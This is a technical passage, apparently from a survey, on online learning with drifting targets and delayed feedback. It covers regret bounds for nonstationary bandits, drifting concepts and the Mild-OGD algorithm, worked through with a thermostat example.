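Their lower bound also divides the game into blocks. In each block of m rounds, one randomly chosen option has a mean reward that is higher than the others by ε. Finding it takes about N/ε² observations, so if ε is about √(N/m), the block ends before the learner can be confident. The learner loses about √(Nm) per block. The changes between blocks add up to about εT/m, which must stay within V, and the shortest blocks that satisfy this have length

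m = N^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3).

With ten options, V = 1 and 10,000 rounds, there are ten blocks of 1,000 rounds, and the best option leads by 0.1. Regret is of order 1,000, compared with about 316 when rewards never change.

The cube root follows from the same argument. With M blocks, the regret is of order √(NTM), which has the same form as the path-length rate. But under a variation budget the adversary can choose M, and it can make many changes if each one is small. A cap on the number of switches prevents this. Besbes and colleagues note that earlier algorithms achieve regret of order √T when the number of switches is fixed.

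The learner has to discard old observations or give them less weight to reach the cube-root rate. Using more observations reduces the effect of noise, but the older ones may no longer describe the current target. Besbes and colleagues restart a bandit version of Hedge every m rounds, discarding everything learned before. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, show that periodic resets, sliding windows and gradual discounting of old observations can all achieve the optimal order.

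Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with two options and a budget of V = 3, repeating each setting 20,000 times. Regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted exponent of 0.67. When the budget grew as √T, the measured exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83. The simulations support the general pattern, but games of at most 40,000 rounds may be too short to show the exact rate.

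Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates the cost of noise from the cost of checking for changes. Let Q cap the sum, over all rounds, of the largest reward variance in each round. Up to one logarithmic factor, the best worst-case regret for a learner that knows Q and V is of order

N + √(NQ) + (NQVT)^(1/3) + √(NT) × min(V, √V),

or T if that is smaller. The four terms are the costs of trying every option once, estimating fixed rewards, tracking changes through noise, and checking options that might have improved.

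In the example with ten options, Q is at most 2,500, which makes the third term about 630. This term shrinks as the noise does, and it equals the last term, 316, when the average variance per round is about 0.03. Below that level the problem is effectively noiseless, but the regret remains of order 316 because the learner still has to keep checking for changes. If it tries all N options every H rounds, the checks add up to NT/H to the regret, and acting on information up to H rounds old adds about HV. The best H makes both amounts √(NVT). When V is well below 1, checking adds less regret, because after trying each option once the learner can permanently drop any that are too far behind to catch up.

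The learner doesn't need to recheck abandoned options if rewards can only fall, as when news articles go out of date. An abandoned option can't have improved, and its past average overestimates its current mean, apart from noise. Seznec, Menard and colleagues use this in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020) to reach the cube-root rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing V or T. They also prove that the cube-root lower bound still holds with noisy rewards, so the assumption simplifies the learner's task but doesn't improve the worst-case rate.

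Seznec and colleagues report that other algorithms reach the cube-root rate without knowing V when rewards can also rise. However, Zhang proves that no single policy can do as well in every noiseless problem as a learner that knows V. The ratio between their rates grows at least as fast as (T/N)^(1/4). A learner that keeps checking loses reward even when nothing changes, but if it almost stops checking, it can miss an improvement for a long time.

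### Drifting concepts

The theory of drifting concepts leads to a similar balance between old and recent data. In each round, the learner predicts the label of a random case and then sees the true label. The target concept belongs to a known class of rules. The complexity of the class, D, is its VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. A single threshold has D = 1, and a linear rule with ten weights and no constant term has D = 10.

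Suppose the learner chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the last m cases. The concept from i rounds ago disagrees with the current one with probability at most iΔ, so using old labels adds an error of at most about mΔ. Even with no drift, m cases leave an error of about D/m, because they can't rule out every rule that is slightly wrong. The total is about

mΔ + D/m,

which is smallest when m = √(D/Δ). Both terms are then √(DΔ). For D = 10 and a drift of 0.001 per round, the best window is 100 cases, and each term is 0.1. A longer window would include too many outdated labels, and a shorter one too few labels.

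Solving for the drift shows how much change is compatible with an error of ε. Helmbold and Long obtained a result of this kind in 1994, and Long removed a logarithmic factor in 1999. As Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, recount, Long's method keeps the error below ε for any drift rate up to order

ε²/D,

once it has seen about D/ε cases. Halving the tolerated error therefore requires drift to be four times slower.

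Helmbold and Long also proved a lower bound of the same order for common classes such as linear rules and rectangles. The proof uses a concept made of n separate intervals, each with its own movable boundary. If a boundary moves so that cases with total probability p change label, the learner typically needs about 1/p rounds to see one of those cases and detect the move. If all n boundaries move this way every 1/p rounds, the drift is np² per round and the learner's error is about np. Setting np = ε gives a drift of ε²/n. However, the constants are loose. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the theorem rules out success only when drift reaches about 0.055, whereas ε²/n is 0.001.

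Hanneke and colleagues use the data to choose the window, so the learner doesn't need to know Δ. Their method finds the longest recent window on which some rule in the class makes only about D mistakes, ignoring logarithmic factors, and requires the same of every shorter recent window. It then predicts with a rule that passes this test. In the example above, about five of the last 100 labels are outdated, so even the true current concept would appear to make about five mistakes. If drift speeds up, mistakes accumulate sooner and the window shrinks. The error bound is nearly as good as if the learner had known the drift in advance, and it holds even when the rate varies or the concept occasionally changes completely.

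### The error floor

When a target drifts at a constant rate, P equals vT. Putting this into the gradient-descent bound and dividing by T gives

average regret ≤ G√(R²/T + 4Rv).

As T grows, the first term under the root goes to zero while the second stays the same, so the bound approaches 2G√(Rv). The lower bound for an interval is about 0.5G√(Rv). Total regret therefore grows in proportion to T in the worst case.

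The other problems also have floors. In the table, w = V/T is the variation per round, and the last column shows how much the floor falls when w is halved.

| Problem | Order of the floor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact target visible after each round | Gv | 50% |
| Curved losses, noisy gradients (squared distance, μ = 1, slow drift) | (σ²v)^(2/3) | 37% |
| Convex losses, worst case | G√(Rv) | 29% |
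| Drifting concepts | √(DΔ) | 29% |
| Bandits without noise | √(Nw) | 29% |
| Bandits with noisy rewards | (Nw)^(1/3) | 21% |

Slowing the change helps least in noisy bandit problems, where even very gradual change leaves a substantial floor on average regret. The floors disappear only if the rate of change falls over time, so that P grows more slowly than T, for example as √T. Average regret then tends to zero. Similarly, Besbes and colleagues show that a variation budget proportional to T forces regret proportional to T, while one that grows as T^β, with β below 1, allows regret of order T^((2+β)/3).

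An error floor can still be much lower than the error of the best fixed decision. In the office whose ideal temperature alternates between 17 and 23 °C every half-year, the best fixed setting was off by three degrees. The ideal moves a total of 12 degrees per year, or 0.033 degrees per day on average, so the long-run bound on gradient descent's error is about 0.8 degrees.

The bound for gradient descent guarantees an error within the tolerated 0.1 degrees only if the ideal temperature drifts by less than 0.0005 degrees per day, or about 0.2 degrees per year. If it drifts by more than 0.008 degrees per day, or about 3 degrees per year, the lower bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee this. Both limits are proportional to ε², as in the theory of drifting concepts, and assume that every report arrives by the end of the day. Wan and colleagues prove that a fixed delay of d rounds raises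 the worst-case regret to order √(dT(1 + P)).

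## The joint bound for delay and drift

With a fixed target, a delay of d rounds multiplies the worst-case regret bound by about √d. With prompt feedback, a target path of length P multiplies the bound by √(1 + 4P/R). When feedback is delayed and the target moves, the bound is multiplied by both factors. Wan and colleagues proved this for any pattern of delays and for path lengths that the learner doesn't know. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for delays up to the time the target takes to cross the set of allowed decisions. For longer delays, no algorithm can keep worst-case regret from growing in proportion to T.

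### When the delay and the path length are known

The simplest case needs no new ideas. Suppose every delay is d and the learner knows P. In the squared-distance argument for gradient descent, the comparator's moves add 4RP to R² and late feedback adds ηG²(d − 1)T. Putting both into the same sum gives

dynamic regret ≤ (R² + 4RP)/2η + ηG²T/2 + ηG²(d − 1)T,

and the best step size turns this into

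dynamic regret ≤ G√((2d − 1)T(R² + 4RP)).

For the thermostat over 10,000 days, the best steps and the resulting bounds are as follows.

| Delay | Ideal temperature | Best step (degrees) | Bound on average regret (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Fixed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 days | Fixed | 0.011 | 0.22 |
| 1 day | Moves 100 degrees in total | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 days | Moves 100 degrees in total | 0.10 | 1.96 |

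The best step size is larger under drift and smaller under delay, so with both it falls in between. The bound is 9 times higher with drift alone, 4.4 times higher with delay alone, and 39 times higher with both.

Ten learners taking turns have a slightly better bound. Skipping rounds cannot lengthen the comparator's path, so the path length for each learner is at most P. Adding their bounds gives G√(dT(R² + 4RP)), or 1.42 degrees per day.

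In practice, delays vary and the learner doesn't know how far the target will move. For this harder problem, Theorem 1 of Wan and colleagues gives

dynamic regret ≤ 16G√(d̄T(R² + RP)),

where d̄ is the average delay. The bound holds for every comparator sequence at once. The learner has to know T, R and G, but neither the delays nor P.

### Mild-OGD

The algorithm behind Theorem 1 is Mild-OGD, short for "multiple delayed online gradient descent". It follows the design of Ader, the drift-only algorithm that runs copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and combines them with Hedge. Delayed feedback requires changes to both the gradient descent copies and the Hedge step.

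Each copy uses steps of size ξ/√h, where h is a running total. Whenever a copy uses a report, h grows by G² times the number of reports then outstanding, including the one in use. If every report takes ten days, h grows by 10G² per day and reaches 100,000G² after 10,000 days. When delays lengthen, h grows faster and the steps shrink sooner, so the learner adapts to delays without predicting them.

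The constant ξ accounts for drift. Its best value is √(R² + RP), which the learner can't compute without knowing P. If the learner sets ξ to R instead, its regret bound grows in proportion to 1 + P/R rather than √(1 + P/R). For the thermostat with a path of 100 degrees, these factors are 21 and 4.6.

Like Ader, Mild-OGD therefore runs several copies, with ξ set to R, 2R, 4R and so on. For 10,000 rounds, it runs nine copies. In the thermostat example, the best ξ is 22.9, and the third copy uses 20.

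Suppose every report takes ten days. On the morning of day 50, each copy proposes a temperature, and the learner sets the thermostat to the weighted average of these proposals. In the evening, the report on day 41 arrives. If the office was too cold on day 41, the slope is −1, and each copy raises its proposal by its own step size. Each copy takes one step for every report that arrives, so it doesn't move on evenings without reports.

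Next, the learner updates the weights with a delayed version of Hedge, which Korotin and co-authors introduced in 2020. It scores each copy on its proposal for day 41, since that is the day the report describes. The score is the slope times the proposal, so copies that proposed a warmer office that day gain weight. In general, a copy's weight is proportional to

starting weight × exp(−α × sum of its scores so far),

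where α shrinks over time according to a running total similar to h. The starting weights favour small steps. With nine copies, they fall from 0.56 for the smallest steps to 0.01 for the largest. The report on day 50 itself has no effect on any proposal or weight until the evening of day 59.

All the copies share one slope, measured at the temperature the learner actually set, as in the refined version of Ader. If each copy needed its own report, the delays could differ between copies.

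### Three sources of error

The proof first looks at one copy and numbers its updates in the order in which they happen. Update t uses the report on some round c, and c equals t if reports arrive in order. The copy's proposal for round c was x_c, but by the time of the update it has moved to y_t. Convexity limits the regret of round c to g · (x_c − u_c), where g is the slope in the report. The proof splits this into three parts:

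g · (x_c − u_c) = g · (y_t − u_t) + g · (x_c − y_t) + g · (u_t − u_c).

The part with y_t − u_t is the ordinary tracking error. Because the proof counts updates instead of days, this part is the same as in gradient descent with prompt feedback. The squared-distance argument bounds it by 2(R² + RP)/η plus the usual error from overshooting in response to each report, where η is the final step size.

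The part with x_c − y_t is the error from stale gradients. The argument for a fixed target also applies here, and the bound depends on the average delay through the total number of intervening updates, T(d̄ − 1). When the target moves steadily, this part of the proof accounts for the learner's lag. A copy that follows the target has to keep moving, and its proposal for day 41 included none of the movement of the next nine days.

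The part with u_t − u_c is the comparator mismatch, which arises only when reports overtake one another. Suppose the ideal temperatures on three days are 22, 21 and 20, the report about day 1 takes three days, and the other two are prompt. Update 1 then uses the report about day 2, and update 2 uses the report about day 1. The proof pairs update 1 with the ideal for day 1, which is one degree higher than the ideal for day 2. Update 2 has the opposite mismatch and update 3 has none, so the absolute mismatches add up to two degrees. With a fixed target, the comparator is the same whatever the order of the reports, so analyses of static regret did not need to handle this term.

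### Bounding the mismatch

No report can be out of place by much more than the maximum delay d, so the mismatch is at most of order dP. This bound is useless if a single report is extremely late. Wan and colleagues found an argument that uses the average delay instead.

The reports can be treated as a queue in which each report's proper place is the number of its round. The learner produces only one report per round, so it can't make its t-th update before the end of round t. A report with delay d_c can therefore fall back by at most d_c − 1 places. When one report falls back, others move forward, so the total number of places lost equals the total gained. The reports are thus out of place by at most 2T(d̄ − 1) places in total. With an average delay of ten days, the average is at most 18 places per report.

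Now choose a threshold of h places. If a report is out of place by no more than h, its mismatch is at most the distance the comparator travels in h rounds. Each stretch of the path counts at most 2h times in this way, so these reports contribute at most 2hP. No more than 2T(d̄ − 1)/h reports can be further out of place, and each contributes at most 2R, the full width of the decision set. The sum is smallest when h = √(2RT(d̄ − 1)/P), and then

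total mismatch ≤ 4√(2RT(d̄ − 1)P).

For the thermostat with an average delay of ten days and a path of 100 degrees, the threshold is 95 days and the mismatch is at most about 38,000 degrees over 10,000 days.

The improvement is clearest when the first report takes 10,000 days and all the others are prompt. The bound based on the maximum delay is then worse than the trivial bound of 100,000 degrees, which is the total if every report is wrong by the full width of the range. The new bound is 12,600 degrees. This is still far from tight, because every other report moves forward by no more than one place and the true mismatch is therefore at most 110 degrees.

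### How much the upper bound guarantees

The constant 16 in Theorem 1 is the sum of 4 from tracking, 2 from overreaction and stale gradients together, 6 from the mismatch, and 4 from combining the copies.

In the thermostat example, with d̄ = 10 and P = 100, the theorem allows an average regret of 11.6 degrees per day. This is not a useful guarantee, because a thermostat left at 20 is never off by more than 5 degrees. If the delay is fixed, there is no mismatch, and using the third copy's actual step sizes in the proof reduces the bound to about 3.7. This is below the 5-degree maximum for a thermostat left at 20, but nearly twice the 1.96 for a single learner that knows P. The theorem is useful for showing how regret grows with delay and drift, but its numerical guarantee is weak. The algorithm may do much better than the bound.

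Dividing by T and writing P as vT gives

average regret ≤ 16G√(d̄(R²/T + Rv)),

which approaches 16G√(Rd̄v) in a long game. Delay and drift enter this limit only through their product d̄v, the distance the target moves during an average delay. Halving the delay therefore reduces the limit exactly as much as halving the drift rate.

For a delay of ten days and a drift of 0.01 degrees per day, the simplest estimate of the harm from delay, Gdv, is 0.1 degrees. The worst-case rate, G√(Rdv), is 0.71 degrees before any constants. The worst-case rate is larger because the worst-case target is hard to locate, and the ratio between the two grows as dv shrinks relative to R.

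### When feedback comes too late to use

Theorem 2 of Wan and colleagues gives the matching lower bound. Let L be 2RT/P, rounded up, or simply T if the path is shorter than 2R. This is the number of rounds that the target, at its average speed, takes to cross the decision set. For the thermostat it's 1,000 days. For any algorithm, any path length up to 2RT and any d, there are losses, comparators within that path length and delays of at most d for which

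- dynamic regret ≥ RGT/√2, if d is greater than L;
- dynamic regret ≥ G√(dRT × max(P, 2R))/4, otherwise.

The construction nests the block argument for delay inside the one for drift. The comparator can jump only between blocks of L rounds, which keeps its path within P. Each block is divided into runs of d rounds, with one coin toss per run, and all the feedback on a run arrives when the run ends.

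With a delay of ten days, the thermostat game has ten blocks of 1,000 days, each with 100 tosses. Each block adds at least 354 degrees of regret, an average of at least 0.35 degrees per day. The simplified formula in the theorem gives half that amount. For a fixed delay of ten days and a known path length of 100 degrees, the best possible guarantee is therefore between 0.35 and 1.42 degrees per day.

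If the delay is longer than L, a whole block depends on one toss. By the time the learner sees the result, the comparator may have jumped to the other end of the range. For the thermostat, the theorem then gives a regret of at least 3.5 degrees per day, but the construction itself gives the full 5 degrees because the comparator gains R every day. A thermostat that stays at 20 never has a regret above 5 degrees per day, so feedback does not help the learner in this game.

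This cut-off applies to a target that stays still and then jumps without warning. If the ideal temperature rose by exactly 0.01 degrees every day, a learner with a model of the trend could do well even with very late reports. A learner given only a limit on the total movement can't guarantee regret below the lower bound.

The upper and lower bounds match in order when the average delay is at least a constant fraction of the maximum. The construction meets this condition because the delays in each run count down from d to 1, so they average about d/2. For long paths, the constants differ by a factor of about 64. If only a few reports are very late, the orders differ too. Theorem 2 guarantees that the lower bound holds for some pattern with maximum delay d, but other patterns with the same maximum can be much easier. For example, if only the first report is late, Theorem 1 gives nearly the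 same rate as for prompt feedback.

### From fixed delays to any order of arrival

Earlier results covered only special cases. According to Wan and colleagues, Wang and co-authors (2021, 2023) studied gradient descent with a fixed, known delay d and obtained regret of order √(dT(1 + P)). They compared the learner with the best decision in each round, and the learner had to know the path length P of those decisions beforehand.

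The first version of the work on Mild-OGD, *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (2024), removed these restrictions. But its bound depended on the average delay only if reports arrived in the same order as the decisions they described. Otherwise, it depended on the maximum delay.

Whether reports keep their order depends on the application. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, defend the assumption that order is kept in parallel and distributed computing, where delays tend to increase gradually, so earlier requests usually finish first. In online advertising, however, a system can be sure that a user did not click only after a long wait, as Lara and Vega (2025) point out in *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization*. A click on a later advertisement can therefore easily arrive before the system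 has given up on an earlier one.

In the extended version, Wan and colleagues use the queue argument to remove the assumption. They also adjust step sizes continuously, instead of using the 2024 version's doubling scheme, and add an algorithm for bandit feedback.

### Delay as a cost of moving

Qiu and colleagues' February 2026 reduction from delay to movement costs also works when reports arrive in any order. It applies each late report to the current decision and counts the resulting error against the learner.

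Suppose the report on day 41 arrives on day 50. Applying its slope to the setting on day 50 misstates the regret by at most G times the distance the setting has moved since day 41, plus G times the distance the comparator has moved. The same is true of every other late report. If the learner moves the setting by one degree while nine reports are missing, this one move can therefore add up to 9G to the total error. Adding up all the moves gives

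dynamic regret ≤ Σ h_t · (x_t − u_t) + G Σ m_t |x_t − x_{t−1}| + GPσ,

where h_t is now the sum of the slopes that arrive at the end of round t, m_t is the backlog before that round, and σ is the largest backlog. The first two sums are the problem with prompt feedback and a movement cost of Gm_t per unit of distance. The last term covers the comparator's movement.

The algorithm of Qiu and colleagues keeps its decision fixed and adds up the incoming slopes until the size of the sum exceeds the current penalty per unit of movement. It then passes the sum to an ordinary learner, which moves once. With nine reports missing, the thermostat would stay at its current setting until "too cold" reports outnumbered "too warm" reports by ten, or the reverse.

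Waiting in this way makes the regret bound depend on the sum of the backlogs. A simpler algorithm in the same paper updates after every report, and its bound depends on the sum of their squares. For a fixed delay d, the first bound scales with √(dT) and the second with d√T, which are 316 and 1,000 when d is 10 and T is 10,000.

The method also covers unbounded decision sets, where R is infinite and the bounds so far are meaningless. An example is an investor who can borrow and sell short without a fixed limit. In place of R, the bound uses M, the comparator's greatest distance from the learner's starting point. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is of order

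G√(d̄T(M² + MP)) + G(M + P)(1 + σ).

The learner doesn't need to know M or P. Like Mild-OGD, it runs copies with different step sizes, but it adds their decisions instead of averaging them. Every copy starts at zero and can lose only slightly more than it would by staying there, so copies with unsuitable step sizes add little to the total loss.

The σ term is small when delays are short and even. With M = 5, P = 100 and a fixed delay of ten days, it is about 1,050, compared with 7,200 for the main term. In the earlier outage example, where the largest backlog is 999, the σ term is about 105,000 and the main term is 16,000. Theorem 1 has no σ term, so on bounded sets it gives the better rate for outages.

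*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (Jacobsen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the reduction to bounded sets and to every time interval at once. A bound on total regret over 10,000 days allows much of that regret to fall in a period when the target was easy to follow. To prevent this, the paper's algorithm regularly starts new copies, each active for 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds, and combines whichever copies are active. The main term of the bound for any interval then depends only on the path and the delays within it.

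Suppose the ideal temperature stays fixed for 9,000 days and moves 100 degrees over the last 1,000, with a delay of ten days throughout. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the main term of the bound is about 10,500 degrees for all 10,000 days. For the first 9,000 days alone it is 3,000, or a third of a degree per day. The bound for an interval also includes a smaller term that depends on the longest delay before the interval began, since old reports can still arrive during it. Jacobsen and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove this term.

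### Predictions, switching costs and non-convex losses

A learner that can guess the missing reports doesn't have to wait for them. Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence*, assume a fixed delay and give the learner a prediction of every gradient it hasn't seen, including the next one. Each update applies the prediction for the coming round and corrects the old prediction for the round whose report has just arrived. Apart from a small term for combining copies, the regret is of order

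d^(3/2) √(1 + P) × √(sum of squared prediction errors).

The bound is constant if the predictions are perfect and grows as d^(3/2) if they are no better than chance, compared with √d for Mild-OGD. Ignoring constants, predictions improve on the usual rate only if their typical error is less than G/d. For a thermostat with a delay of ten days, guesses of "too cold" or "too warm" must be wrong less than once in 400 days. Abdullah and colleagues attribute the extra power of d to making the bound adapt to the accuracy of the predictions. A learner with poor predictions can ignore them and choose its steps for the worst case.

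Moving sometimes has a real cost, as when a data centre switches servers on and off. The 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues adapts Mild-OGD to losses that include the distance moved in each round, by counting each copy's movement in its score. It assumes convex losses with bounded slopes and a bounded decision set. The regret remains of order √(dT(1 + P)), where d is the maximum delay. If reports arrive in order, the regret depends on the total delay instead. The reduction by Qiu and colleagues handles the same problem by adding the real cost to the artificial one, and allows the real cost to change over time.

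Lara and Vega assume a bounded decision set and quasar-convex losses instead of convex ones. The slope of a quasar-convex loss at any point has to give useful information only about the direction of the minimum, so the loss can otherwise be very irregular. The comparator is the minimizer in each round. If slopes are bounded, they report regret of order d√(TP), which is linear in the maximum delay d, but their theorem gives the smaller order √(dT(1 + P)) + dP when the step size is tuned to P.

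Lara and Vega report regret of order dP when slopes also shrink towards zero near each minimum. The average regret is then of order dv, which matches the simplest estimate of the harm from delay. However, their proof divides by a step size that must shrink as d^(−3/2), so for long delays it seems to support only a bound of order d^(3/2)P.

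## How short the delay must be

The joint bounds limit the regret that a given delay can cause. People who run a learning system often want to know instead how long feedback can take if they can tolerate an average regret of ε. Wan and colleagues don't give formulas for this delay, but the ones below follow from their two theorems with a little algebra.

### Two limits

The upper bound on average regret is 16G√(d̄(R²/T + Rv)), where d̄ is the average delay. It stays within ε if

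d̄ ≤ ε² / (256G²(Rv + R²/T)).

A target that moves v per round takes R/v rounds to travel a distance of R. In a game much longer than that, the R²/T term is negligible, and Mild-OGD guarantees an average regret of at most ε if

d ≤ ε² / (256G²Rv).

The lower bound in a long game is G√(dRv)/4 per round. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an average regret of ε if

d > 16ε² / (G²Rv).

This second formula applies to tolerances up to about 0.35GR. For a tolerance of GR or more, the learner needs no feedback, because it can play the centre of the decision set every round, and the centre is never further than R from the target.

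The second limit is 4,096 times the first, regardless of the other quantities. If R = G = 1, the drift is one millionth per round and the tolerance is 0.1, a delay of 39 rounds is safe and a delay of more than 160,000 rounds is not. The theorems don't establish whether delays between these limits are safe. With one decision per minute, that unresolved range runs from 39 minutes to 111 days.

Even a delay of 39 rounds is safe only in a very long game. The safe delay is 38 rounds in a game of 100 million rounds and 19 in a game of one million. In a game of fewer than about 26,000 rounds, the theorem can't guarantee an average regret of 0.1 even with prompt feedback.

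Loose constants account for most of the gap. For a fixed delay and a known path length, the sharper upper and lower bounds approach 2G√(dRv) and about 0.5G√(dRv) per round. The limits on the delay are then ε²/(4G²Rv) and about 4ε²/(G²Rv), or 2,500 and 40,000 rounds in the example, which still differ by a factor of 16.

These limits follow from a rough argument. With a fixed target and a delay of d, it takes about d(RG/ε)² rounds to bring the average regret down to ε. A moving target has to stay in roughly the same region for that long. If we let it travel a distance of R in that time, then d(RG/ε)² can be at most R/v, so d can be at most ε²/(G²Rv), which is 10,000 rounds in the example.

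When delays vary, the safe limit applies to the average delay, and the other applies to the maximum under the worst pattern of delays.

### The distance moved during one delay

Like the joint bound, both limits depend on d and v only through their product, the distance the target moves during one delay. Dividing by R shows the condition without units. The safe limit becomes

dv/R ≤ (ε/GR)² / 256.

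On the right, GR is the largest regret per round for a learner that stays at the centre. The tolerance in the example is GR/10. The safe limit then allows the target to move 1/25,600 of the radius during a delay, and the other limit allows at most 16%.

Making decisions more often does not change the product dv. In the continuous-time model of Ryabchenko and colleagues, decisions and reports happen on one timeline, and a report's delay is the number of decisions the learner makes while waiting for it. Suppose reports about the office take ten days and the ideal temperature moves 0.01 degrees per day. With one decision per day, d is 10 and v is 0.01. With one per hour, d is 240 and v is 0.01/24. The product is 0.1 degrees in both cases. The ratio d/T, which determines how much regret the starting phase adds, also stays the same, so the bound on average regret does not change.

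Having 24 times as many reports does not help in the worst case, because the losses stay the same for the length of a delay and the extra reports only repeat what the first one revealed. More frequent decisions do help while the interval between them is longer than the real delay. If the office resets the thermostat once a month and reports arrive within a day, d is 1 and the target moves 0.3 degrees per round. Daily resetting reduces that movement to 0.01 degrees per round. Once the interval is as short as the delay, only faster reports or a slower target can relax the limit.

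In experiments on data streams, Awad and Sengar (2026), in *When Does Oversampling Help?*, divide the label delay by the number of rounds an old concept takes to turn into a new one. If the target moves at constant speed during this transition, the ratio equals dv divided by the total distance the target moves. At a ratio of 0.25, the target has covered a quarter of that distance before the first label from the transition arrives.

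### What a late report reveals

The limits above apply to adversarial losses when each report contains only a slope. More informative reports allow much longer delays. The table compares three cases with R = G = 1 and a drift of one millionth. The adversarial case uses the sharper constants for a fixed delay.

| Late feedback | Limit on the delay | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position of the old target | ε/(Gv) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
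| Labels of random cases (D = 1, constants ignored) | (ε − 2√(DΔ))/Δ | 98,000 | 8,000 |
| Adversarial slopes, safe | ε²/(4G²Rv) | 2,500 | 25 |
| Adversarial slopes, too long | 4ε²/(G²Rv) | 40,000 | 400 |

Dividing the tolerance by 10 divides the first limit by 10 and the adversarial limits by 100. When the tolerance is strict, the kind of feedback can therefore matter more than how quickly it arrives.

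Suppose each report gives the ideal temperature for the day it describes, and the learner always uses the latest report. Yang and colleagues analyse this policy with prompt feedback, and their argument also works with a delay. The regret in any round is at most G times the distance the target has moved in the last d rounds. Each move counts in at most d rounds, so the total is at most GdP. The first d rounds, before any report arrives, add at most GdR. In a long game, the average regret per round is therefore at most Gdv. For a learner that can see where the target was, this confirms the simplest estimate of the harm from delay.

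No learner can do much better when the target is unpredictable. Suppose a coin toss every d rounds decides whether the target moves up or down at speed v, and the learner finds out the result d rounds later. The loss is G times the distance to the target. By the k-th round after a toss, the two possible targets are 2kv apart, so every decision has an expected loss of at least Gkv. The average over d rounds is about Gdv/2, apart from effects at the edges of the range. A delay of much more than 2ε/(Gv), or 200,000 rounds in the example, is therefore too long even with exact reports.

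The target's speed matters less if its movement is predictable. Suppose its step changes by at most a from one round to the next. A learner that extends the last known step over the whole delay has regret of at most Gad(d + 1)/2 per round, so the delay can be up to about √(2ε/(Ga)). If the step takes a million rounds to change by one millionth, a is 10⁻¹² and the limit on the delay rises from 100,000 rounds to about 447,000.

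Research on time-varying optimization contains similar results, although the lag there usually comes from the algorithm's slowness and not from late reports. *Time-Varying Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that a continuously adjusting system's tracking error falls to zero exponentially fast if the system adds the known motion of the target to its own. If the target's motion is unknown, the paper proves only that the error stays within a bound, which designers can lower by making the system adjust faster. *A Regression-Based Prediction-Correction Method for Stochastic Time-Varying Optimization Problems* (2025) predicts the next optimum from noisy estimates of earlier ones. With polynomial predictions and a target path whose q-th derivative is bounded, one part of the error shrinks as the q-th power of the sampling interval, so for q = 2, sampling twice as often reduces this part to a quarter.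 Noise in the estimates is a separate source of error.

*Feedforward Density-Driven Optimal Control (D2OC) for Tracking Time-Varying Distributions* (2026) reports experiments on how much error prediction can remove when a group of agents follows a moving distribution. When the average speed of the agents' reference points rose from 0.23 to 1.13 metres per second, the mean error of the original controller rose from 0.49 to 1.28. With a prediction of the motion, the error stayed between 0.34 and 0.39. The remaining error is mostly unrelated to lag, since the part at right angles to the motion fell only from 0.31 to 0.23. The benefit shrank as the predictions got worse, and partial compensation worked better when the predictions overestimated the motion.

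Random movement can also be less harmful than Gdv suggests, because much of it cancels out. *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel* (Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu, 2017) studies a receiver that estimates a continuous random walk from delayed samples. If the sampling times don't depend on the signal, the best estimate is the latest sample to arrive. Its mean squared error is proportional to the sample's age, so the typical error grows with the square root of the delay. A target that takes independent random steps with a typical size of one millionth needs about 10 billion rounds to move a typical distance of 0.1, while a steady drift of one millionth per round covers that distance in 100,000 rounds.

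The age of a report doesn't determine its error in general, since a signal can barely change for a while and then change quickly. Sun and colleagues find that the best sampler waits until the signal has moved by a certain amount, and never sends a new sample while an earlier one is in transit. This can give a much smaller error than keeping samples as fresh as possible. *Optimal Sampling under Cost for Remote Estimation of the Wiener Process* (2024) reports a similar result for random signals that tend to return to an average value. Minimizing age is optimal for a sampler that ignores the signal, but a sampler that uses the signal's past values can do better. Both results assume the sampler can observe the target directly, which a learner usually can't.

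**Random samples.** When each report is the label of a random case, the learner needs a window of recent labels. With delay, the newest label in the window is already d rounds old. Using the drift rate Δ and the complexity D from the theory of drifting concepts, the error from a window of m labels is about

dΔ + mΔ + D/m.

The delay term doesn't depend on m, so the best window is still √(D/Δ) and the error is of order

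√(DΔ) + dΔ.

In the earlier example with a window of 100 labels, where D is 10 and the drift is 0.001, a delay of 10 rounds adds 0.01 to two error terms of 0.1 each. A delay of 100 rounds adds 0.1, as much as either term. So delay matters little until it is close to the length of the window. In the table, D is 1 and the drift is one millionth, so the window contains 1,000 labels and contributes an error of 0.002, which leaves almost the whole tolerance for the delay.

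A theorem of Helmbold and Long makes this more rigorous. As Hanneke and colleagues restate it, the rule with the fewest mistakes on a large enough window has an error of at most ε if the concepts that produced the labels disagree with the present one by at most ε/24 on average. The labels need not be recent, so a window of m labels can be delayed by about ε/(24Δ) − m/2, which is about 4,000 rounds in the example if the window is short. The limit is still proportional to ε, and it is lower than 98,000 because of the factor of 1/24.

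Noisy labels require longer windows. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), the statistical error of a window of r samples falls only as 1/√r. With constants of 1 and a drift of one millionth, the best window is about 6,300 samples, its error is about 0.019, and the delay can be at most about 81,000 rounds.

When the target is fixed, the delay only withholds the latest samples. *Para-active learning* (2013) proves this for a learner that chooses which labels to request, with an error bound that subtracts the delay from the number of rounds in the usual bound. After 10,000 rounds, a delay of 100 raises the bound's main term by about half a percent.

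More frequent decisions can help here, unlike in the adversarial case, as long as each brings a new independent label. With 24 times as many labels per day, the drift per round is 24 times smaller and √(DΔ) falls by a factor of almost five. But dΔ stays the same, because it is the change during the real delay.

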